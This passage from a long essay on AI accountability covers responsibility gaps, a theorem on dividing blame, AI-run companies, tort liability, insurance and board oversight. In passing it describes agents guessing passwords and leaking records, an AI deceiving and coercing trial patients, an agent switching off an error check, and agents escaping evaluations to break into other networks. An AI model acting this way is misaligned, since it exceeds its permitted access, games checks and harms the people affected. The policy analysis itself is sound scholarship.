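Other philosophers deny that this is much of a problem. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs questioned whether such gaps are troubling. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) classes him among the "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. In *There is no AI responsibility gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard focused on the forward-looking duty to put things right, which someone can have without being at fault.

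Blycha and colleagues make a legal argument that supports the deflationists, though for a different purpose. Courts ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not exactly how it happened. The bank could have predicted that an agent with open internet access might enter a system without permission, even though it could not have predicted that its sub-agent would try this password on this website. Published incidents had already shown agents exceeding their instructions. On this reasoning, an agent's unpredictability is a risk its deployer knows about, so it cannot excuse the deployer.

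That answers most of Matthias's worry, since ordinary moral judgement works in much the same way. We blame a drunk driver even though he had no idea which pedestrian he would hit. The argument doesn't cover harm of a kind nobody had reason to expect, or harm that occurs despite every sensible precaution. In those cases it may be true that nobody is to blame, as when a careful driver's new tyre bursts. The nurses whose pay records leaked still need someone to pay for the damage and secure the data, and the law can give that duty to a company without blaming it.

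### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga reject the deflationary answer for some systems. They claim to prove that if AI agents are autonomous enough, no one can fairly divide responsibility for everything that a group of people and agents does together. A fair division, they say, must satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: only participants whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility for it.
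- Foreseeability bound: no participant's share exceeds the probability of that outcome, given the participant's action and what the participant knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share reaches some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem covers groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and at least one AI agent. For example, the loan officer and an agent might work out the terms of a loan together, each responding to the other's changes until they agree. The paper measures the agent's autonomy by multiplying the share of its actions that its supervisor would not approve by the share of its beliefs that she cannot work out from her own information. If those shares are 0.8 and 0.75, the agent's autonomy is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

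The paper argues that some outcomes depend only on the members of such a loop, and that no member can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − A, where A is the lowest autonomy among the loop's AI agents. In the example, the officer and the agent can each bear at most 40 per cent of the responsibility, or 80 per cent together. Nobody else affected the outcome, so the remaining 20 per cent belongs to no one and the division is incomplete.

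A loop with n members can cover at most n × (1 − A), which is less than 1 whenever A is greater than 1 − 1/n. Tibebu and Shemtaga write this threshold as 1 − 1/|C_min|, where C_min is the smallest feedback loop containing both people and AI agents, and |C_min| is its total number of members. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.75 for a loop of four. The contradiction follows from attributability, the foreseeability bound and completeness, and does not require non-vacuity.

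The paper works through three imaginary organisations. A hospital with a three-member loop has an autonomy of 0.175, well below its threshold of 0.667. A trading firm comes close to its threshold with an autonomy of 0.621, and would leave a tenth of the responsibility unallocated if that rose to 0.7. In a government office, officials review what AI systems produce, but the systems don't adapt to the officials' responses while a decision is under way, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply.

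Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 synthetic groups, each with five people and five AI agents, random autonomy levels and random connections. Every group with a relevant loop and autonomy above its threshold had unallocated responsibility, and no group below its threshold did. The program calculated the unallocated share from the same formula that sets the threshold, so the test confirms only that the model is consistent with itself, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge. Nobody has yet measured these autonomy levels in working systems.

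### Do the premises describe real systems?

The theorem depends heavily on the foreseeability bound, which is stricter than any ordinary idea of responsibility. Suppose a man speeds through a village, taking a one in a hundred chance of hitting someone, and hits a cyclist. The bound limits him to 1 per cent of the responsibility. If no one else contributed, the other 99 per cent belongs to nobody, even though no AI is involved. The paper says that a complete division always exists below the threshold, but its proof assumes that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100 per cent. That assumption fails in the driver's case, where they add up to only 1 per cent.

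The proof also holds only if nobody outside the loop can affect the outcomes. Real agents have developers who trained them, managers who gave them access to other systems, and usually someone who could have switched them off. An outsider can change the loop's output by changing its input, even if the loop's rules stay the same, as the paper argues they do. If we treated the OpenClaw agent and the volunteer it attacked as a loop of two, the operator would be outside it and bear no responsibility, while the victim could bear some.

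Larger loops have higher thresholds because more members share the total. If two managers joined the loan officer and the agent, and each of the four could bear 40 per cent, together they could cover 160 per cent. Adding people would then make responsibility easier to allocate, whereas the problem of many hands is that more contributors make it harder. The paper's method can also assign most of the responsibility to software. If the three members of the hospital's loop had equal foresight, two-thirds would go to two AI models, which can't explain themselves to a patient's family or compensate them.

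Other assumptions fit some systems better than others. The paper assumes that every loop settles into one stable pattern. This could describe a negotiation over loan terms, but it hardly describes an agent that deletes a database before anyone can reply. The paper also assumes that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and following its own policy. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that this is less natural for models that absorb human intentions only through their training data, and they offer a version of the theorem without that assumption.

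The paper concludes that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. This is true partly by definition, since the paper counts an agent as less autonomous when its supervisor can see more of its reasoning. If the bank showed the officer enough of the agent's reasoning to cut the hidden share of its beliefs from 0.75 to 0.5, the agent's autonomy would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. That is below the threshold for a loop of two, so transparency would have solved the problem.

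### What liability rules give up

The theorem usefully shows that the demand that every harm be fully accounted for can conflict with the demand that nobody answer for more than they could foresee. People sometimes make both demands, and the law has long resolved the conflict by dropping one of them.

Strict liability removes the foreseeability limit. If the bank's agent caused the leak, the bank could owe the nurses the full cost, however unlikely the leak had seemed. The nurses would still have to show that the bank's agent caused the leak, so the rule requires a form of attributability.

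Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The employer can be liable even if it did nothing to cause the particular wrong and could not have foreseen it. To apply this rule to an AI agent, a court or legislature would have to treat the agent's conduct as if it were an employee's.

Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. If the bank and the agent's supplier are both liable for £100,000, the nurses can collect all of it from the bank, which can then try to recover part from the supplier. The nurses collect only once, but each defendant owes 100 per cent. Their shares therefore add up to 200 per cent instead of dividing a single whole, which does not satisfy completeness in the paper's sense. The doctrine can also make a defendant pay for more than it could foresee.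 Tibebu and Shemtaga cite it as a precedent for the shared forms of accountability they think highly autonomous systems will need.

### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues doubt that holding people liable will be enough, because nobody can monitor every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of using one. They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. The law may punish Walmart if the company encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it, but the law also punishes the employee, who was in the best position to prevent it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to act on AI agents in a similar way.

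That would require knowing which copies and sub-agents pursue the same goals, which they call "thick identity". They give the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If the authorities always punish Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. Punishing the wrong copy of an AI agent would likewise fail to deter the copy that acted.

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. It would be bound by whatever its agents did with its credentials, even if a sub-agent had exceeded its authority. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and paying damages would leave the company with less of both. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the agents in charge to supervise their sub-agents carefully, and badly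 run A-corps to go out of business.

The proposal gives AI a functional kind of personhood, in which the law grants the legal powers needed for a practical purpose without claiming that the software is conscious or deserves moral concern. Companies are legal persons in the same sense. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested an "electronic person" status that would carry liability, and Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through an algorithm.

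It is uncertain whether AI agents would respond to the threat of damages as Arbel and colleagues expect. They offer an online simulation in which language models react to changing legal penalties, but it doesn't test an agent managing real assets over several years. The design also treats an act without the A-corp's credential as legally not the A-corp's act, so the A-corp might not be liable for the sub-agent that guessed a payroll password and showed no credential to anyone. Arbel and colleagues would rely on penalties for unregistered activity, but it would again be difficult to find out who was behind that activity.

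A more serious objection is that A-corps would protect the people who profit from them. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners. Suppose the nurse's bank sets up an A-corp with £50,000 to run its lending agent. The A-corp earns £1 million a year, which the bank takes as dividends. When wrong refusals turn out to have cost applicants £3 million, the A-corp has only its original £50,000 to compensate them, because the bank has taken the profits. Air Canada failed to persuade a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but an airline whose chatbot belonged to an A-corp would have a better argument.

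Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already "pierce the veil", making owners pay personally when a company has too little capital, mixes its money with theirs or serves as a cover for fraud. They want courts to do so readily for A-corps. Owners would also remain liable for harm they ordered or carelessly caused, and an owner that let its A-corp negotiate on its behalf would be bound by the result. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as an incentive for people to register their agents, but would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

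Even with these replies, the applicants would have to win a lawsuit before they could get the bank's money. The article also acknowledges that an owner who disagrees with its agents' plans might withdraw the A-corp's assets and close it. That would remove the victims' compensation and therefore the agents' reason to be careful.

A legislature could adopt the register without creating the new kind of company. If every agent's credential led to the bank itself, the applicants could claim against all of the bank's assets, and the bank would have a strong reason to limit what its agents could do. Sole traders and small firms might then hesitate to use agents at all. That is a fair argument for limiting their liability, but it doesn't extend to large banks, which need little encouragement to use agents.

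## Civil liability and compulsory insurance

If a register or log identifies the bank that runs an AI agent, the people the agent harmed know whom to sue. Civil liability lets a court order the bank to compensate them. It also gives the bank a reason to prevent such harm, though how strong a reason depends on what victims have to prove and how much the bank can pay.

### How damages change a company's decisions

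Suppose the developer of the bank's scoring system could test it for £300,000. Without the test, there is a 5 per cent chance that the system will cost borrowers £20 million. The test would reduce that chance to 2 per cent, so the expected harm (probability multiplied by size) would fall from £1 million to £400,000.

A developer that never pays for harm to borrowers saves nothing by testing. If it always pays in full, a £300,000 test saves it £600,000, so it has reason to run the test even if no regulator orders it or knows that it exists. But this works only if victims sue and win. If they recover just 40 per cent of their losses, the test saves the developer £240,000, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it.

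### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, victims can recover only from someone who failed to take reasonable care. The 3,000 nurses whose pay records the bank's sub-agent exposed would have to identify a precaution the bank should have taken, such as restricting the sub-agent's internet access. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove the other elements of their claim.

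| What the victim must prove | Negligence | Strict liability for a product | Strict liability for a dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of a kind the law compensates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A causal link to the defendant's conduct or product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A defect in the product | No | Yes | No |
| A duty of care and a failure to meet it | Yes | No | No |

The last column covers activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that developing the most advanced AI is one of these activities, like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

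In theory, if courts made no mistakes, negligence and strict liability would both lead companies to take every worthwhile precaution, but companies would undertake more risky activity under negligence. Say a careful bank earns £1 each time it sends an agent to check someone's income, and each check still causes £2 of expected harm to strangers. Under negligence the bank owes nothing, so it runs a million checks a year, whereas under strict liability it has to pay for the harm, so it loses £1 on each check and stops.

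Negligence also requires a court to decide what a reasonable AI developer would have done, in a field with few settled standards. Strict liability leaves that judgement to the developer, which knows the system better.

However, strict liability can discourage products that are safer than what they replace. If a driverless car halved the number of accidents, its manufacturer would have to pay for every remaining accident, including those for which no human driver would have been at fault. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report by the legal research institute LawAI, therefore favours strict liability for only some AI harms and possibly lighter rules for technology that has proved safer.

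### Why a $10 billion company declines a worthwhile precaution

The small lender with £2 million in assets had little reason to prevent £50 million of harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). It can also arise for very large companies.

A hypothetical AI developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $200 million precaution would halve that chance, cutting the expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million, so it is well worth the cost to society. But the developer cannot lose more than $10 billion, so the precaution would cut its own expected loss only from $100 million to $50 million, and it declines to spend the $200 million.

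Now suppose the developer must carry insurance that makes $50 billion available to victims, at a premium equal to the claims the insurer expects to pay. The premium is $500 million without the precaution and $250 million with it, so the developer takes the precaution to save $250 million in premiums.

| Amount victims can collect | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Worth $200 million to the developer? |
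|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| $30 billion | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million | No |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |

The calculation assumes that the harm comes in one size, that the developer cares only about its average financial result, and that courts always hold it liable for the full amount. It leaves out lost customers and a damaged reputation, which also give companies reasons to be careful. The $50 billion is the total victims can collect, including from the developer itself. Above all, the calculation assumes that the insurer can see the precaution and passes on the full saving. If the insurer charged $500 million regardless, the developer would save nothing by being careful, whereas it would save $50 million without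 insurance. Economists call this weakening of the incentive moral hazard.

A developer would not buy this cover voluntarily, because it would have to pay $500 million to insure against losses that would cost it only $100 million on average. That is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

The precaution becomes worthwhile once victims can collect $40 billion, but the insurance market may not offer that much cover. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a company combining several of the largest commercial policies could get at most $20 billion. Even if the developer added $10 billion of its own, the precaution would save it $150 million, and it would still decline to take it.

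Companies seem to respond to these incentives. Trout cites two studies of environmental harm. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that small companies multiplied in hazardous American industries as liability for slow-developing diseases grew, which suggests that larger companies were leaving dangerous work to firms that could not pay damages. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that after Texas required oil and gas producers to hold insurance or a similar guarantee, environmental outcomes improved and some small producers left the business.

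Only some AI developers are judgment-proof at this scale. Trout thinks companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay $20 billion, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. In 2025 he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have to raise the money from investors just after causing a disaster.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Compulsory insurance could not cover a catastrophe that bankrupted both the developer and its insurer. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases, where compensation is not feasible. It proposes making developers pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals the same danger, a court would add to the compensation an amount for the catastrophe the developer had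 risked.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and some fall ill and sue. The company was lucky that the system revealed its faults in a way that people survived. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one patient's award:

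S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the patient's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm for which no court could make the company pay.
- CP is the patient's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm for which courts could order compensation.
- EP measures how closely the patient's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut it by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
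- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

Suppose the system created a one in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, so N is $100 million. The patients' losses total $20 million, and one patient lost $1 million, so her share is 5 per cent of N, or $5 million. If her injury is a better warning than most, with an EP of 0.6 against an average of 0.4, her award rises by half to $7.5 million.

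Much depends on how a court reads CT. Weil defines it as expected harm, but also writes that estimating it means finding out how much harm the system did. If, before the trial, there was only a one in ten chance of injuring anyone, the expected compensable harm was $2 million, not $20 million. With $2 million in the formula, the patients would together receive $1 billion if the injuries occurred, so the company's expected payment before the trial would be $100 million, which matches N. With $20 million, its expected payment would be only $10 million, so reading CT as the harm done would remove most of the deterrence.

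The first reading would face constitutional limits in the United States. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of ordinary compensation. Punitive damages of $7.5 million for a $1 million injury might be upheld, but $1 billion for a $20 million injury probably would not be. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so they would have to change that rule to impose them on a developer that was merely unlucky or careless.

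Estimating N is harder still. Weil suggests that evaluators list every route to catastrophe they can think of, test whether the system is capable of each, and estimate how likely it would be to take each one. The sum of these estimates is a minimum, because there may be routes nobody thought of. A jury would have to base its estimate on what the developer knew or should have known at the time, not on the later accident. If one expert put the chance of disaster at one in 10,000 and another at one in 10 million, their figures for N would differ a thousandfold.

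A developer might also try to suppress the smaller accidents, for example by hiring staff to phone every trial patient. This would prevent injuries without making the AI any less deceptive. In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says it is why the formula needs to put heavy weight on EP. Under the formula, such cheap fixes would not reduce the developer's expected punitive damages unless they prevented the injuries altogether. A developer that managed this would pay no damages, even though the catastrophic risk remained.

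Some catastrophes may come without warning, and Weil acknowledges in a post for LawAI that liability works badly for these. He adds that it would be unfair to hold a company liable for harm caused by a rival that cut corners to catch up with it.

Punitive damages work only if the defendant can pay them, so Weil would also require insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. But some American states, including California and New York, do not let insurers cover punitive damages and would have to make an exception.

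### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect its customers. It can charge careful companies less, make customers bear part of each loss, and refuse to cover anyone who ignores its safety conditions. American car insurers jointly fund a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Yet insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to meet requirements only on paper or hide information to avoid liability.

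Trout concludes that a broad insurance requirement for AI companies would probably produce shallow supervision. He favours a narrow requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. A developer could not meet the requirement with its own insurer that covered no one else, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although he states that it did not fund the research.

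The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for nuclear accidents in the United States. Each plant must buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor they run. The two layers provide roughly $16 billion. In a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove fault. The Act also caps total liability, and Congress decides what to do about any harm above the cap.

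After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers quickly paid living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect plants. Every operator had reason to support it, since each would have to pay for an accident at another operator's reactor.

More than 90 large American reactors share the second layer. Five AI developers contributing $158 million each would raise only $790 million. To raise $50 billion, each would have to contribute $10 billion, which is everything the developer in the earlier example has. The government can also make insurance a condition of a nuclear operator's licence, but most AI developers don't need a licence. AI companies also guard their methods from rivals much more closely than power companies do.

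The cap also weakens the incentive to take precautions. If the developer in the example could never owe more than $16 billion, the precaution would save it at most $80 million, so the developer would skip it. A cap makes an industry easier to insure by leaving part of the risk with the public.

### What insurers cover and exclude

The existing market is far smaller than either scheme would need. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which the head of the AI insurer Testudo said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no one sells it.

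Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, checked 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53 per cent of these, excluded it in 20 per cent and left their position unclear in 27 per cent. Several products cover false statements by AI, copyright claims and models whose performance declines over time. Much of this evidence is marketing material, so Leung and colleagues treat the share covered as an upper limit. An insurer could still reject a claim because of the policy's exact wording.

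None of the products covers the failure of one widely used model across many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 million claim. If the banks use unrelated systems, about ten will claim each year, and the insurer can set aside $10 million plus a margin. If they all use the same model, a single faulty update could make them all claim at once. The insurer would then pay nothing in most years but have a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer could fail just when all the banks are claiming.

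Many ordinary policies cover AI only because they do not mention it, and insurers have begun to add explicit exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes standard forms, published in January 2026, that let insurers exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI in general business liability policies. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion removes coverage for claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI. The standard forms are optional, and the broker Marsh has urged insurers not to use them. A small clinic with such an exclusion could be unable to pay damages if its note-taking software invents a symptom and a patient is injured as a result, even though the same injury caused by a tired doctor would be insured.

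Insurers can also discourage honest reporting of safety problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could in some circumstances deny executives liability cover because of a safety problem reported internally under a voluntary industry agreement. That would punish executives who ignored a warning, but it could also make executives reluctant to have warnings put in writing.

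### European law from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a victim must prove a defect and a causal link to the damage, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release.

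Once a victim's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant records. If the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), manufacturers cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose later if it came from their own update or from a missing security update. Victims generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

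The Directive would do little for the nurse, even if her bank were in the EU. It covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, property damage, and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. A refused loan is a financial loss, and a leak does not destroy or corrupt the data. The nurse would have to rely on privacy, discrimination or contract law, or on national negligence rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also notes that the Directive excludes purely financial loss when discussing companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its agent with the client.

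The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier, mainly through access to evidence and a presumption of causation, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which do not yet apply.

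The reformers have a better argument about harm during testing, which a Green member wanted a new law to cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and the system that caused the harm included an unreleased prototype. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed another member, Brando Benifei, about the gaps the withdrawn proposal left.

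Italy has filled part of the gap. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that a decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets courts order the disclosure of logs and other AI records. If a defendant has breached the AI Act and someone suffers damage, the court presumes that the breach caused it unless the defendant proves otherwise. Victims can also sue the defendant's insurer directly. But the AI Act's main duties for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027, so few lenders will breach the Act before then.

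National governments must write the Product Liability Directive into their own law. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that in October Germany was well advanced and Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Ireland had not published a draft five days before the deadline. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a similar change to strict product liability.

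### American bills and lawsuits

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so claims depend mostly on state law. Members of Congress have proposed opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from many lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers publish technical information about their models.

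A Rhode Island bill from 2025 comes closest to Weil's view of strict liability. It would make developers liable, however careful they had been, when their system injures someone other than its user by doing something that would be negligent or intentionally wrongful if a human did it. By contrast, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let the state penalise developers of advanced models but give injured people no new right to sue.

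Courts have meanwhile begun to apply existing law to AI. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had talked to for months. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT's alleged part in his suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product.

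*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to the nurse's situation. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's applicant-screening software discriminated against him when he applied to more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that employers made the decisions. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if the employers had handed it part of their traditional hiring work. If other courts adopt that reasoning, developers may find it harder to leave all the liability with their customers.

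Punitive damages can greatly increase the amount a company owes. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver had relied on its Autopilot system. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The award is the largest for a death involving automated driving. Tesla said it would appeal.

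AI companies may also lack a defence that protected earlier internet companies. A 1996 law known as Section 230 largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. In a report cited by Hindustan Times, Moody's expects the law to be less useful to AI companies because they contribute materially to the content.

### Where liability runs out

Victims may be unable to prove causation even when a system has clearly caused harm. If 100 in every 1,000 patients with some illness suffer a complication under ordinary care, and a hospital's AI triage system raises this to 150, nobody can tell which 50 patients the system harmed. Each of the 150 has only a one in three chance of being among them. Civil courts usually require proof that causation is more likely than not, so all 150 could lose. A court could instead award each patient a third of their loss. The hospital would then pay the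 right total, but some patients would get too much and others too little. If courts instead presumed causation, some defendants would pay for harm they did not cause.

Damages also come after the harm. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to rescue a failing physics simulation. The agent could make the job finish by switching off the check that reveals the error. A scientist who did this would risk her career, but the agent has no career to lose, and a lawsuit affects it only through changes its operator makes. Liability therefore prevents harm only if the operator restricts the agent's permissions beforehand. Compulsory insurance helps because the operator pays for the risk in every premium, before any judgment.

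Large companies can bear these costs more easily than small ones because they can spread a premium over more customers and afford better lawyers. Some of the small Texas oil producers did not survive their insurance requirement. But a small developer that could never pay for the harm it risks keeps its costs down by leaving victims to bear the losses. Tying the requirement to a model's dangerous capabilities would spare most start-ups, though not a small company with a very dangerous model.

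Finally, some harms are too large for any fund. All American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which must also support every other risk they cover. Existing policies almost certainly exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout has suggested that governments could charge developers premiums for disasters that no commercial insurer would cover. Nobody would be left to compensate after human extinction, so a premium for that risk would in effect be a tax. To set it, someone would have to estimate the same unknown probability that Weil's formula requires.

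Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers liability because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil's argument is more convincing for harms that a developer or its insurer can pay for. Van der Merwe and his co-authors have the stronger argument for a catastrophe that neither could pay for, because a regulator that can block a model's release does not have to collect damages afterwards.

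## Company boards, ownership structures and internal controls

The company itself pays damages and insurance premiums, so these prevent harm only if the people who run it respond to them. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can stop a product launch. Company law requires directors to watch for serious risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed who chooses their directors. In September 2026, six technology companies promised the White House that their boards would oversee a common set of safety controls.

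### The duty of oversight

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. In the 1990s Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement in 1996 and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that news of serious problems reaches them. He also wrote that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

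The Delaware Supreme Court set the test for holding directors liable for failed oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A plaintiff must show that the directors either utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either way, the directors must have known they were neglecting their duty. Carelessness is not enough, and most large companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for it.

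Few lawsuits accusing directors of failing to oversee their company survived a motion to dismiss until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. A listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people in 2015. Managers knew that tests had found the bacteria in Blue Bell's factories, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of the results. The board had no committee for food safety, and no rule required managers to report on it to the directors. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court held that the board itself needed a system for monitoring the company's most important risk, and let the case proceed. The case later settled for $60 million.

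A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives who run a company. Shareholders alleged that the head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must report serious warnings to their superiors, though usually only about their own area. He later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem. He also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst, because the directors could fairly decide whether the company should sue him.

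### Why most claims fail

A shareholder who brings an oversight claim sues on the company's behalf (a derivative suit). Because the board normally decides whether a company sues, the shareholder must either ask the board to sue or convince the court that the board cannot decide fairly, usually because at least half its members would probably be liable themselves. She must do this before she can question witnesses or demand emails, so she relies mainly on board papers that shareholders have a right to inspect. In 2025 Delaware narrowed that right mostly to formal documents such as minutes.

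Delaware judges also distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. In 2009 one dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about the mortgage market, because it is the board's job to decide how much risk to take. A 2022 case about the software company SolarWinds is closer to AI. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update that up to 18,000 customers installed, and the board had heard no report on cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge considered this poor supervision but dismissed the case, because nothing suggested that the directors had acted in bad faith or let the company break the law.

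When shareholders sue directors on a company's behalf, any money recovered goes to the company. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders accused the directors of having no system for monitoring aircraft safety and of treating the first crash as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The passengers' families had to bring their own claims against the company.

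### A board that ignores a safety warning

Suppose the head of safety at an AI developer tells the board in March that its agents broke out of their test environment in 3 of 40 trials. The minutes record her presentation but no questions. In June the agents break into a hospital's network and delete patient records, and the developer pays $300 million in fines and compensation.

If she had had no way to reach the board, a shareholder could argue that the case resembled Blue Bell's. Here the board had a working reporting system, so the shareholder has to show that the directors deliberately ignored what they heard. Their best defence would be that they believed the chief executive when he assured them the engineers had fixed the fault, which may have been foolish but was not bad faith. If he had hidden the test results from them, he could be liable under the McDonald's ruling, though the directors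 might still decide whether to sue him.

The shareholder's case would be stronger if the law had required the board to act. An article on Mondaq argues that AI regulation is too fragmented to give directors a standard for knowing they have done enough. That also leaves plaintiffs without a rule to cite. California's SB 53 provides one for the largest developers by requiring them to publish a safety framework and follow it. If this developer's framework said it would stop testing after a breakout, continuing would be illegal as well as risky.

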